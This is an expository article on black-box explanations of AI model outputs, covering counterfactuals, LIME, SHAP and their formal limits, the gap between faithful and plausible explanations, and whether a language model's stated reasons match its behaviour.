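# Black-box explanations of AI outputs, and what they show about fairness and justification

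## What is a black-box explanation, and what kinds are there?

A black-box explanation explains why an AI model gave a particular output without describing the model's internal workings. It may be an observation, which describes how the output changes with the input, or a justification, which argues that the output was right or at least acceptable. Such explanations are part of explainable AI (XAI), a field that developed around models whose workings even their developers often cannot follow. Lenders, insurers and courts use such models to score people. Chatbots built on large language models also write out reasons for their own answers when asked. The kind of explanation a person receives matters because a justification can be sound even when the model reached its decision on other grounds.

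A trained model is a function that a computer program has fitted to examples. *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2018) uses the following notation. Each example is a record *x* with *m* features (such as a borrower's income, debts and years in their current job) and a label *y* (repaid or defaulted). A learning algorithm *L* takes a dataset *D* of *n* such pairs and returns a predictor *b*, so that *L*(*D*) = *b*. For a new applicant with record *x*, the predictor returns *b*(*x*), an estimate of the label, and the bank lends or declines accordingly. If *b* behaves as though it contained a rule such as "refuse anyone whose debts exceed half their income", this is because training adjusted the numbers inside *b* until they had that effect, not because anyone wrote the rule. A language model is the same general type of function, but it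 takes a stretch of text and returns probabilities for what comes next.

People call *b* a black box when an observer either has no access to its internals or has access but finds them too complex to understand, as Mittelstadt explains in *Interpretability and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*. COMPAS, which American courts use to score the risk that a defendant will reoffend, is a black box in the first sense because its maker keeps the formula secret. A large neural network with published parameters is a black box in the second sense. Disclosure would solve only the first problem. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) notes that a model may also be transparent to its developers but a black box to everyone else. A loan applicant typically faces both lack of access and complexity.

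In the term "black-box explanation", "black-box" describes the explanation, not the model. *SUBPLEX* (Chan, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) characterises black-box approaches as those that relate inputs to outputs without showing the mechanism in between. Even a model whose formula is public can be explained this way. A mechanistic explanation, by contrast, describes the internal computation that produced the output.

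### Four statements about one loan

Suppose that a bank's model declines a loan application, and that the applicant asks why. She might hear any of these:

| Statement | Kind | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| "With more income, you would have got the loan." | Observation | Running the model on the same application with higher and higher incomes, and getting a refusal every time |
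| "Your debt lowered your score most." | Observation | Varying the other entries and finding one that pulled the score down further |
| "High debt often leads to default, so declining was prudent." | Justification | Loan records in which heavily indebted borrowers repay as reliably as others |
| "The model divides debt by income, multiplies the ratio by a weight of −3 and adds the other weighted inputs, and your total fell below the cut-off." | Mechanistic | Reading the model's parameters and finding a different computation |

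The last column is the better guide to the classification. Anyone who can run the model can check the first two statements without looking inside it. The simplest check is a paired test, which runs the model on two applications that differ in one respect and compares the outputs. Checking the mechanistic statement requires access to the parameters and some ability to interpret them. Checking the justification requires no access to the model. A statistician could confirm from records older than the model that high debt precedes default, and this would still be true if the model had turned the applicant down because of her postcode.

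Real letters tend to mix observation with justification. "We declined your application because your debt is high, and high debt often leads to default" contains an observation (debt made the difference) and a justification (debt is a good basis for the decision). The justification is easy to agree with, and a reader who does may well accept the observation too, although the justification doesn't support it.

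Researchers call the first observation a counterfactual explanation and the second a feature attribution. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) makes a related distinction between "attribute identity" explanations, which name the inputs that counted, and "attribute use" explanations, which convey something about where the boundary between decisions lies. "Your debt lowered your score most" is an attribute identity explanation, and it gives the applicant no idea whether paying off a tenth of the debt would help. "With more income, you would have got the loan" shows her the direction of the boundary, but without a figure she doesn't know how much more income she needed.

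*Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (2025) points out that the same decision on the same input can have many explanations, including arbitrarily many counterfactual ones. Less debt, a longer job history or a smaller loan might each have reversed the refusal. These statements could all be true, and someone at the bank chooses which ones the applicant reads.

### How other authors divide the field

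The literature has no settled vocabulary for these distinctions, and some of its terms are misleading. Mittelstadt notes the confusion and separates explanations of a model's functionality (what goes on inside it) from explanations of its behaviour (what led to a specific output). This is close to the division between mechanistic explanation and observation. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* uses "justification" for any explanation of a specific decision and "teaching" for explanations with a wider scope. In that usage, all four statements to the applicant are justifications, including the mechanistic one.

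*Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) comes closer to the distinction at issue. It lists four functions that an explanation may serve: factual (which inputs and procedures influenced the outcome), normative (why the standards applied are just), actionable (how to correct the outcome or have someone review it) and institutional (who approved the judgment and who supervises it). An explanation can serve one function without serving another. For example, a list of feature contributions is not by itself a legal or ethical justification. The normative function still fits the loan example only loosely, because it justifies the lending standard, whereas the statement about prudence justifies a refusal under that standard, and a bank might be able to justify one but not the other.

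Guidotti and colleagues sort by task, and both Mittelstadt and Chan and colleagues take over their scheme. It has three ways of explaining an existing black box:

- Model explanation. From the black box *b* and a dataset, one builds a second predictor that people can understand, such as a single decision tree, and that imitates *b* across the board. This is a surrogate model, and its branches serve as the explanation of *b*.
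- Outcome explanation. The aim here is to account for one decision, so the comprehensible predictor has to imitate *b* only for the record in question.
- Inspection. One builds no substitute predictor, and instead produces a picture or text that represents some aspect of the model's behaviour, for instance a graph of predicted risk against debt.

Their remaining category, transparent box design, consists in avoiding the problem by training a comprehensible model in the first place.

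A surrogate can be measured by its accuracy, which is the share of cases in which its output matches the true label, and by its fidelity, which is the share in which its output matches the black box's. If a decision tree matches the bank's model on 940 of 1,000 applications, its fidelity is 94%, but this does not measure how often either of them correctly predicts repayment. For the other 60 applicants, the tree provides reasons for a decision that the bank's model did not make, and an applicant cannot tell whether she is one of them. Mittelstadt reasonably objects to calling the surrogate itself an "explanation", because it is a tool for deriving explanatory statements about the original model, and those statements then need checking.

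The statement about prudence does not fit this scheme, because Guidotti and colleagues are concerned with representing what the model does, and an argument that a refusal was sensible does not do that. *Explanatory Pluralism in Explainable AI* (Yao, 2021) adds a social dimension that can accommodate something like it. Yao starts from the neuroscientist David Marr's three levels for analysing information-processing systems (the problem solved, the procedure used and the physical realisation) and adds a fourth for the social role that a model fills. The resulting scheme has two axes, one running from mechanistic to social and the other from particular to general.

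Each of the four combinations has a name. A diagnostic explanation identifies what contributed to a particular output. An expectation explanation identifies general regularities in the model's behaviour, such as a guarantee that small changes to the input will not disrupt it. An explication makes an output understandable to a particular person, and a role explanation justifies using the model in its social setting. Yao separates them because each has to meet a different standard. A person's medical qualifications bear on whether it was acceptable for them to write a prescription, but do not settle whether the prescription was correct. Similarly, a bank may have excellent reasons to score applicants with a model and still have refused a particular applicant by mistake.

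Yao's classification differs from the one used for the loan in two ways. Yao classes LIME and Shapley values, which estimate how much each input contributed to an output, as mechanistic. Both methods can work from inputs and outputs alone, so the loan classification would count their results as observations. Also, a role explanation defends using a model in general, while a justification may defend a single output.

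Herman (2017), in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*, divides surrogates and similar simplified explanations into descriptive and persuasive ones. This division is different from the one between observation and justification, though the two look similar. A descriptive strategy produces the explanation most faithful to the model that the chosen format, such as a decision tree, allows. A persuasive strategy gives up some fidelity to suit the reader's preferences, knowledge or mental capacity. Even shortening an explanation counts as persuasive, as when researchers fit a tree forty levels deep and cut it down to ten so that people can follow it.

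A persuasive explanation in Herman's sense can be an honest account of the model, but less exact than it could have been. The boundary between persuasive and descriptive explanations is also somewhat movable. Herman allows the format to include a limit on complexity, and if that limit is ten levels, the best possible ten-level tree counts as descriptive. In the ordinary sense, an explanation is persuasive if it makes people accept an output, whether or not it is accurate. Observations, justifications and mechanistic accounts can all be persuasive in this sense.

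An explanation may also be meant to persuade from the start. A company may want an auditor without technical training to believe that its model has some property, for example that it ignores race. An explanation designed to produce that belief will differ from one designed to find out whether it is true. Herman describes how research meant only to find out the truth can come to favor persuasive explanations. Researchers evaluate their methods on human users, who put more trust in explanations that match what they already expected. Other researchers then notice and copy the methods that score highest. The methods may gradually become less faithful to the models they are supposed to describe, even though nobody set out to mislead.

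### Faithful and plausible explanations

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish two qualities that many authors had conflated. An explanation is plausible to the extent that people find it convincing, and faithful to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction. Black-box explanations leave out that process, so they need a slightly weaker definition of faithfulness. A black-box explanation is faithful if it gives the factors that in fact determined the output.

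The loan example shows that an explanation can be plausible or faithful without being both. Suppose the model refused the applicant because of her postcode, and would have refused her even if she had no debts. A letter blaming her debts would be plausible but unfaithful. Now suppose that past applicants who typed their names in capitals happened to default more often, that the model learned this pattern in training, and that her capitals led it to refuse her. A letter saying so would be faithful, but most people would think it was a clerical error. It would also be more valuable than the first letter. An explanation sometimes sounds wrong because the model is wrong, and a bank that discarded implausible explanations would lose its evidence of such errors.

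Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and assumes the explanation reflects how the model reasoned. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in this case, because the judge is relying on it to be faithful. They argue that human ratings of an explanation's quality measure plausibility and cannot measure faithfulness, because people who could see that the explanation matched the model's reasoning would not have needed it. They also object to testing explanations against correct answers, because this brings in what the model should have done, and a method should be able to explain a mistaken prediction as well as a correct one.

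Better user performance doesn't show that an explanation is faithful either, as they illustrate with a thought experiment. Imagine a system that claims to highlight the words a model relied on, but actually highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when the highlighting looked sensible, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be false as a claim about the model. They admit that the example is contrived, but any correlation between plausible explanations and correct outputs will produce some of the same effect.

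What of the justification, "high debt often leads to default, so declining was prudent"? Taken strictly it is neither faithful nor unfaithful, because it makes no claim about what determined the output. It turns into an unfaithful explanation when somebody offers it, or takes it, as the cause of a refusal that had another cause. (Philosophers mark a similar difference among people's reasons for acting, between the motivating reason that moved the agent and the normative reasons that count in favour of the act.)

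Evidence from outside a model can show which inputs made a difference while leaving open how the model got from input to output. One program might compute a score by formula while another looked it up in an enormous table, and the two could agree on every possible applicant. No paired test would separate them. They are a counterexample to an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg find beneath existing tests, that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. Without that assumption, even a surrogate with perfect fidelity may not be a faithful account of the process. Outside evidence can better support the weaker notion of faithfulness, because if two programs return the same output for every input, a change in income makes the same difference in both. In practice nobody runs a model on every possible input, so even the weaker claim rests on a sample.

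Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation approximates the model and so loses information, so a determined critic can nearly always find an input where the explanation doesn't match the model. They call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, for which task and over what range of inputs. The bank, for example, might establish that its explanations match the model well for salaried applicants but poorly for self-employed ones.

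### Precursors in expert systems

Designers of AI systems faced the gap between reasoning and explanation decades before machine-learned models became common. MYCIN, from the 1970s, was an early expert system, a program that applied rules taken from human specialists. It helped doctors choose antimicrobial drugs, and a doctor could ask why it needed a piece of information or how it had reached a conclusion. Its answers came from a trace, a record of the rules it had applied. *Explanation as a Primary Task in Problem Solving* (Wick, 1994) describes two ideas that followed. William Swartout's XPLAIN recorded the medical principles behind its rules, so it could give reasons for a rule as well as cite it. William Clancey's work added explanations of a system's overall plan for solving a problem.

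A trace is a mechanistic explanation, and a faithful one if nobody tampers with it, but traces were hard for anyone but an engineer to follow. Wick and Thompson (1992) made this complaint in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* and proposed to stop treating the explanation as an edited copy of the trace. In their system, REX, a second problem-solving process put together an argument for the conclusion that the user could follow. Wick calls the expert system's own steps the "line of reasoning" and the second process's argument the "line of explanation". He acknowledges that the explanation may substitute a simpler strategy when the system's real one is too complicated for a user.

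His defence is that human specialists do the same. They remember only fragments of how they solved a problem, so when asked, they rebuild an account from those fragments and textbook knowledge. He suggests that this freedom may be part of what makes human explanations good. The defence works if a good explanation is one that teaches the user why the conclusion is sound, but not if the user wanted to know what the program did. Reviewing this period in *Explanation in Human-AI Systems*, Mueller and colleagues (2019) add that a justification can deceive if it aims only to convince. In their example, citing the eminence of the physicians who supplied a system's knowledge may encourage people to adopt the system but teaches them nothing about its limits.

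Ye and Johnson (1995), in *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, tested which kind of explanation convinces people most. They asked twenty practising auditors to evaluate the output of a simulated expert system for auditing, and gave them three types of explanation (trace, justification and strategy). Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justification changed the auditors' attitudes most. The laboratory sample was small, and the study measured whether the auditors believed the system's conclusions, not whether that belief was warranted. The result is still suggestive evidence about persuasiveness, particularly for the fields where Ye and Johnson expect it to apply, in which decisions require judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. Lending is somewhat like this. A bank that rejects an applicant never learns whether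 she would have repaid, so the facts will seldom contradict a convincing reason for the refusal.

Research on explanation then dwindled along with expert systems, in what Mueller and colleagues call an "explainability winter" from the early 1990s to the early 2010s. When interest returned, the models had changed. MYCIN's designers could print out its rules because people had written them, but a neural network has no such rules, and a trace of its computation would be an immense list of multiplications and additions. According to *Understanding XAI Through the Philosopher's Lens* (Mattioli, Cinà and Pelillo, 2024), explaining a model therefore now often means finding a more interpretable surrogate that approximates it, and the most popular methods for doing so lack rigorous guarantees.

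## How can an output be explained from inputs and outputs alone?

Someone who can run a model but cannot see its internal workings can still experiment on it. She can change an entry in a loan application, run the model again and see whether the score changes. Paired tests, counterfactual explanations, local surrogates and Shapley values all rely on such runs, whereas the reasons a language model writes for its own answers do not. The four methods differ in which inputs the tester tries and how she summarizes the results for an applicant.

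### Paired tests

Suppose that a bank's model looks at only two things, whether an applicant has a good income and whether her debt is low, and that the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 0.6. The model has four possible scores:

| | High debt | Low debt |
|---|---|---|
| Poor income | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Good income | 0.5 | 0.9 |

A loan applicant with low debt and a low income scores 0.3 and is refused. A paired test that changes only her income gives 0.9. Nothing else differed between the two runs, so her income explains the difference in score and is why she was refused the loan. (Language models usually add some randomness to their outputs, so a tester has to run each version many times and compare frequencies.) The bank's past decisions are weaker evidence, because applicants with good incomes also differ from other applicants in many other ways.

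The result holds only for the pair tested. If the applicant had high debt, the same improvement in income would add 0.3 instead of 0.6, and the bank would refuse her either way. A test that finds no change is also weak evidence that an input doesn't matter. Real models take income as an amount, and a score that doesn't change between £30,000 and £35,000 may jump at £40,000.

### Counterfactual explanations

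A paired test changes the input and measures the effect on the output. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed starting instead from the output the person wanted and searching for the smallest change to the input that would produce it. In their example, an applicant is told that she was earning £30,000 and that the bank would have lent to her if she had earned £45,000.

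Let *x* be the application, *b* the model and *y′* the score that the applicant needed. The search looks for an altered application *x′* that solves

min over *x′*, max over *λ*: *λ*(*b*(*x′*) − *y′*)² + *d*(*x*, *x′*)

The first term grows as the model's output for *x′* gets further from the target score *y′*, and the second grows as *x′* gets further from the real application. In practice the search raises *λ* step by step until the output is close enough to *y′*. Wachter and colleagues used an optimiser that follows the model's gradients, which requires more access than a customer has, but the resulting explanation mentions only inputs and outputs. Different random starting points can lead to different counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several, because the nearest one may involve something the applicant cannot change.

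The answer depends heavily on the distance *d*, because the "smallest" change is undefined until someone decides how many pounds of income are equivalent to a year in a job. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each input by that input's median absolute deviation, a measure of how widely it varies among the records, and adding the results. If this deviation is £10,000 for income and £4,000 for debt, then earning £15,000 more counts as a change of 1.5 and owing £8,000 less counts as a change of 2. Of the two, the search would return the statement about income. This distance also tends to favour changing a few inputs over changing many slightly, which makes the explanation easier to follow.

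One example of a poor choice of distance involves a small neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, previous grade average and entrance exam score. One black student had a grade average of 2.4, an exam score of 28.5 and a predicted grade well below the mean. The search looked for the nearest record with a mean prediction. With plain squared distance, it returned a white student with a grade average of 4.8 and an exam score of 29.4. For another student, it returned a grade average of −1.6. Grade averages span a much narrower range than exam scores, so even large changes to them added little to the distance. Once the distance accounted for each input's spread, the first student's counterfactual became a white student with a grade average of 2.6 and an exam score of 35.7.

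The same network scored all the students, but the counterfactuals changed race for black students and not for white students. A counterfactual that changes someone's race is therefore evidence that race affected the prediction, but one that doesn't change race does not show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one way to get a different output and there may be others.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* that if a counterfactual is known to be the nearest, we also know that every closer application would have been refused. Practical search programs cannot guarantee that they have found the nearest one. Their counterfactuals establish the outcome for only one other application, and if the model is irregular enough, an applicant who raises her income to £46,000 instead of £45,000 could still be refused.

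### Local surrogates

A counterfactual gives one way to change the output, but it doesn't say how much each input counted. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations), which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), estimates this by fitting a simple surrogate to the model's behaviour around a single input. For a program that classifies texts, it works like this:

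1. Make thousands of altered copies of the text by deleting words at random.
2. Run the classifier on each copy and record the output.
3. Give each copy a weight, which is smaller the more the copy differs from the original.
4. Fit a linear model to the weighted results, using only a handful of words.

The explanation consists of the words that the linear model uses and the number it attaches to each. Formally, LIME chooses the simple model *g* that minimises *L* + *Ω*(*g*), where *Ω*(*g*) measures how complex *g* is and *L* measures how badly it imitates the black box:

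*L* = Σ *π*(*z*) (*b*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², with *π*(*z*) = exp(−distance(*x*, *z*)² / *σ*²)

The sum runs over the altered copies *z*, and *σ* sets how quickly a copy's weight falls with its distance from *x*.

Ribeiro and colleagues tried LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism, with 94% accuracy on posts held back from training. For one post, LIME gave weight to "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those belonged to the atheism group.

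LIME's weights describe the model near one input, and they may be wrong elsewhere. Suppose a score rises by 0.01 for every £1,000 of income up to £50,000, and then stops rising. For an applicant on £30,000, the surrogate gives income a weight of 0.01 per £1,000. For an applicant on £80,000, it gives income no weight. Each surrogate is accurate near its own applicant's income but would mislead the other applicant. The first could even mislead its own applicant about incomes far from hers, because it predicts that an income of £70,000 would add 0.4 to her score, when the true figure is 0.2.

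Someone also has to choose how large a neighbourhood the surrogate covers. Wachter and colleagues fitted straight lines to a curve around the same point, over ranges of different widths, and some lines sloped up while others sloped down. They then imagined a person who wants to bring her score down to −10. According to the line that best matches the curve at her position, an input of −2.5 would achieve this, but the real score there is 91.5. A counterfactual search finds that an input of 2.15 would work. They admit that the comparison is somewhat unfair, since a counterfactual would not help a person who wanted to know the slope.

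A linear surrogate also has trouble with inputs whose effects depend on each other. Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, borrow an example about identifying a creature with six legs and four wings. Someone who thinks it is a bee will probably not change her mind if it has three wings, since it may have lost one. If it has two wings, she may decide it is a fly, and she will call it a spider only if it has eight legs and no wings. No single weight for wings describes these judgments. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that local surrogates can be very useful to people who know where they are accurate but can mislead people who do not. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the altered copies and showing users the result.

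An outsider would struggle to check such explanations. *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard* (Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg, 2024) studies what users could learn by pooling the decisions and explanations they receive and looking for inconsistencies. If the model takes many inputs, they may need a very large number of cases. An explanation that covers only a tiny neighbourhood will apply to hardly anyone else, so there will rarely be a second decision to compare it with.

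### Shapley values

The weights that LIME produces depend on settings such as *σ*, which its designers chose by judgement. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, sought to derive weights from general requirements instead. Their method, SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), uses Shapley values, which in game theory divide a team's winnings among its members. SHAP treats the inputs as the team members and the change in the model's output as the winnings.

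Let *F* be the set of all inputs, and let *v*(*S*) be the output when only the inputs in *S* are present. Input *i* receives

φᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (|*F*| − |*S*| − 1)! / |*F*|! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* that leaves out *i*. The second bracket is the amount that *i* adds when it joins the inputs in *S*. To see what the first bracket does, imagine the inputs arriving one at a time in random order. The first bracket is the probability that the inputs in *S*, and no others, arrive before *i*. The Shapley value is therefore the average amount that *i* adds on arrival.

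For an applicant with a good income and low debt, the model in the first example returns 0.9. If "absent" means a poor income or high debt, the calculation has two orders to consider:

| Order of arrival | Income adds | Low debt adds |
|---|---|---|
| Income, then debt | 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3 | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 |
| Debt, then income | 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 | 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.25 |

The two averages add up to 0.7, the gain from 0.2 to 0.9. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. Their other two requirements are that an absent input gets a value of zero, and that an input's value must not fall if the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much in every combination. They show that Shapley values are the only additive weights that satisfy all three. The exact calculation needs every combination of inputs, over a billion for thirty inputs. They therefore also show how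 to estimate the values with a regression like LIME's that uses a different formula to weight the samples.

These requirements don't settle what the numbers mean to an applicant. In the example, a good income adds 0.3 to the score of an applicant with high debt and 0.6 to the score of one with low debt, so its Shapley value of 0.45 isn't the amount it adds for any applicant. The model adds a further 0.3 when an applicant has both advantages, and the Shapley formula splits this bonus equally between them. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, suggest treating such explanations as statistics that summarise a complicated function. Statisticians ask what question a summary answers before they use it, and Bordt and colleagues complain that researchers who study explanations seldom do.

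### Different models with the same explanation

Different models can produce the same Shapley values. Suppose a second bank's model scores applicants 0.2 with neither advantage, 0.65 with a good income only, 0.45 with low debt only and 0.9 with both. Income now adds 0.45 and low debt adds 0.25, whichever is added first. Both banks would give an applicant with both advantages the same explanation, but only the second would lend to someone with a good income and high debt.

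A paired test cannot distinguish a formula from a lookup table that gives the same scores, and neither can the other three methods. One program might store the four scores from the first example in a lookup table. Another might start at 0.2, then add 0.3 for a good income, 0.1 for low debt, and another 0.3 for having both. Its programmers might have included the last 0.3 because people with both can better withstand a setback. The Shapley formula uses only outputs, so for both programs it gives 0.45 for income and 0.25 for debt.

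Models that agree on every past case can disagree on the next one. Imagine that half of a bank's past applicants had a good income and low debt, and the other half had neither. Model A uses only income, and gives a score of 0.9 if it is good and 0.2 if it is poor. Model B uses only debt, and gives 0.9 if it is low and 0.2 if it is high. Both models fit the bank's records perfectly, but the first applicant with a good income and high debt would get 0.9 from model A and 0.2 from model B. Anyone able to run the bank's model could invent such an applicant and find out in one run which model the bank uses, but someone with only the records could not.

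### Correlated inputs

Models A and B also show that a surrogate can cite a variable the model never used. Suppose the bank used model A, and an analyst fits a surrogate to the bank's records. The rule "0.9 if debt is low, 0.2 if it is high" reproduces every score, so its fidelity is 100%, even though model A ignores debt. Real inputs are seldom perfectly correlated, but a surrogate limited to a few inputs, or lacking the input the model relied on, can still use a correlated one instead. A dispute over race in a surrogate for the COMPAS score is about whether this happened. LIME reduces the problem by making altered copies in which the inputs vary separately, but some copies may not resemble any real case.

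SHAP involves a similar choice. Most models cannot accept a blank entry, so SHAP replaces a missing input with a range of values and averages the outputs. The interventional version draws these values from the whole population. The conditional version draws them only from people who match the applicant on the inputs that are present.

An applicant with a good income and low debt scores 0.35 above the average of 0.55 in the same records, and the explanation has to account for that difference. If the bank uses model A, interventional SHAP attributes 0.35 to income and nothing to debt. Conditional SHAP attributes 0.175 to each, because everyone in the records with low debt also has a good income. Conditional SHAP would give the same explanation for model B.

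*Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (2023) uses an example of this sort to argue that conditional values can mislead. Others find the same property useful. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) explains that some researchers want to detect indirect influence, and so want to credit an input that helps predict the inputs the model uses. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) gives the example of a model that uses body mass index but not weight. Learning a patient's weight still changes the output one should expect from the model.

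Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) argue in *True to the Model or True to the Data?* that neither version is better in general. A researcher looking for biological relationships may want an explanation that is true to the data, while a credit applicant needs one that is true to the model. This seems right, and it means that only the interventional version can be called faithful when we ask which inputs determined a refusal, as with Model A, whose decision did not depend on the applicant's debts.

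Interventional SHAP can mislead because it runs the model on combinations of inputs that never occur together. In *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025) constructed a function whose output on real data clearly depends on a certain input, even though that input's SHAP value is zero at every real data point. They chose the function's behaviour on the unreal combinations so that the contributions cancelled. Scientists often discard the inputs whose SHAP values have the smallest average size over a dataset, so they could discard an input that affects the output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that if the analyst first shuffles each column of the dataset independently and computes the SHAP values on the shuffled records, a small average does show that dropping the input will have little effect.

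Correlated inputs can also make an explanation depend on chance in training. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, discuss a credit model that uses income and debt-to-income ratio, which are typically strongly correlated in lending data. A model can predict repayment about equally well by relying mainly on either. If a bank trains the model twenty times with different random seeds, SHAP may rank income first in about half of the models and the ratio first in the rest. Caraker and colleagues found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets.

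Caraker and colleagues prove that no ranking of correlated inputs can always be faithful to the model, stable under retraining and free of ties. Where two inputs are interchangeable, some equally good models will rely more on one and some more on the other, so a faithful ranking has to change from model to model and can't be stable. They propose averaging SHAP values over 25 or more trained models and reporting a tie when the inputs are interchangeable. That is a sensible way to learn about the data, but a single model refused the applicant, and the average may not describe it. As they say, SHAP correctly computes the Shapley values of each model. The rankings are unstable because retraining can produce a different model.

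### Formal limits and some answers to them

Applicants usually want to know what would happen if something about them changed. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that attribution methods cannot reliably answer this if they are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on some baseline. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of its inputs, each input's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP satisfies both conditions, and so does Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a straight path from a baseline to the input. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as a continuous counterpart of Shapley values.

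Suppose the applicant wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her score. She has an attribution for income and can use any rule to infer the answer from it. The rule has one worst-case probability of being right among models where the score rises, and another among models where it falls. Bilodeau and colleagues show that these two probabilities never add up to more than 1, so in the worst case no rule does better than tossing a coin.

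The reason is that a complete and linear attribution depends partly on how the model treats people unlike the applicant. However the model behaves near her, changing its behaviour elsewhere can give her income any attribution. A model in which more income helps her and one in which it hurts her can therefore produce the same number, so no rule based on that number can be right about both. The proof needs a class of models flexible enough to allow these changes, which includes neural networks of moderate size but not linear models.

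SHAP can give misleading results even on models that weren't designed to defeat it. Bilodeau and colleagues show that, for a simple family of curves with one random coefficient, the sign of the attribution is wrong more than a quarter of the time. They also trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard datasets, including one on credit approval, and compared the attributions with what happened when they varied the inputs directly. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and simple gradients did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did well on images. These were small networks and particular tasks, so SHAP may do better on other models. Still, the results make it unsafe to assume that a positive SHAP value means "more of this would help".

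Günther and colleagues have since extended the negative results to other kinds of explanation and worked out when they stop applying. They start with every model the bank might be using. Learning the applicant's score rules out some of these models, and an explanation is informative, in their sense, if it further limits what the remaining ones could predict for a random sample of other people. If the possible models include decision trees of any depth, SHAP values are uninformative, and so are counterfactuals that may not be the nearest, even when a thousand explanations are given instead of one. A deep enough tree can put each person in the sample in a separate small region of inputs, give that region any score, and still produce the required explanations.

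If the tree's depth has a known limit, both kinds of explanation become informative. A bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by disclosing how complex its model is. The negative result also sets a demanding standard by counting only what an explanation rules out with certainty. Someone who thinks highly irregular models are unlikely might still learn something from SHAP, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic inference to later work.

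Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, trace some of SHAP's failures to the use of averages in *v*(*S*). They give an example with two inputs, each 0 or 1:

| | Second input 0 | Second input 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First input 0 | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| First input 1 | 1 | 1 |

When the first input is 1, the output is 1 regardless of the second. But when both inputs are 1, the first input's SHAP value is 0 and the second's is 0.25. The average of all four outputs is 0.75. Fixing the first input at 1 raises the average to 1, a gain of 0.25. Starting instead by fixing the second input at 1 raises the average to 1.25. Fixing the first input then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25 that cancels the gain.

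Létoffé and colleagues keep the Shapley formula but replace the average with a logical test. For instance, *v*(*S*) can be 1 if fixing the inputs in *S* guarantees the output, and 0 if it does not. The first input then receives 1 and the second 0, which agrees with what paired tests would find. A guarantee is easy to check when there are only four possible combinations of inputs. For a realistic model, it requires either analysing the model's internals logically or sampling its behaviour, and a sample can support a guarantee only for the cases it includes.

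Another approach measures how far an existing explanation can be trusted. In *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025) devised an algorithm that gives probabilistic guarantees about the stability of any attribution method's results, without access to the model's internals. They tested it on images and text.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model many times to find out, which amounts to a large series of paired tests. This approach also has to assume a limit on how fast the output can change as the inputs change, but the same assumption would not make SHAP or Integrated Gradients reliable. By their formula, if the output can change no faster than the input, five randomly chosen runs have about a 92% chance of detecting that a shift of up to 5% in one input moves the output by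 1%. When ten inputs are varied together, a similar chance of detection takes roughly 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

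## Do a language model's stated reasons match its behaviour?

The four methods in the previous section all require someone to run the model repeatedly. With a language model, it is easier to ask the model why it gave an answer. The reply, called a self-explanation, often describes the model's behaviour well enough to help an observer predict its other answers. But some self-explanations leave out the factor that determined the answer, and these can sound as sensible as the accurate ones.

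### How a model comes to explain itself

Suppose a doctor gives a chatbot a patient's record and asks whether the patient has heart disease. The model computes probabilities for the next piece of text, the software picks a piece and adds it to the conversation, and the cycle repeats until the answer is complete. If the doctor then asks why, the software adds her question to the conversation and the same process generates an explanation. That explanation is therefore further output from the model, not a readout of the computation behind the answer. Unlike MYCIN, a language model keeps no readable record of its steps. According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a model's strategies lie in the billions of computations it performs for every word, and its developers cannot simply read them.

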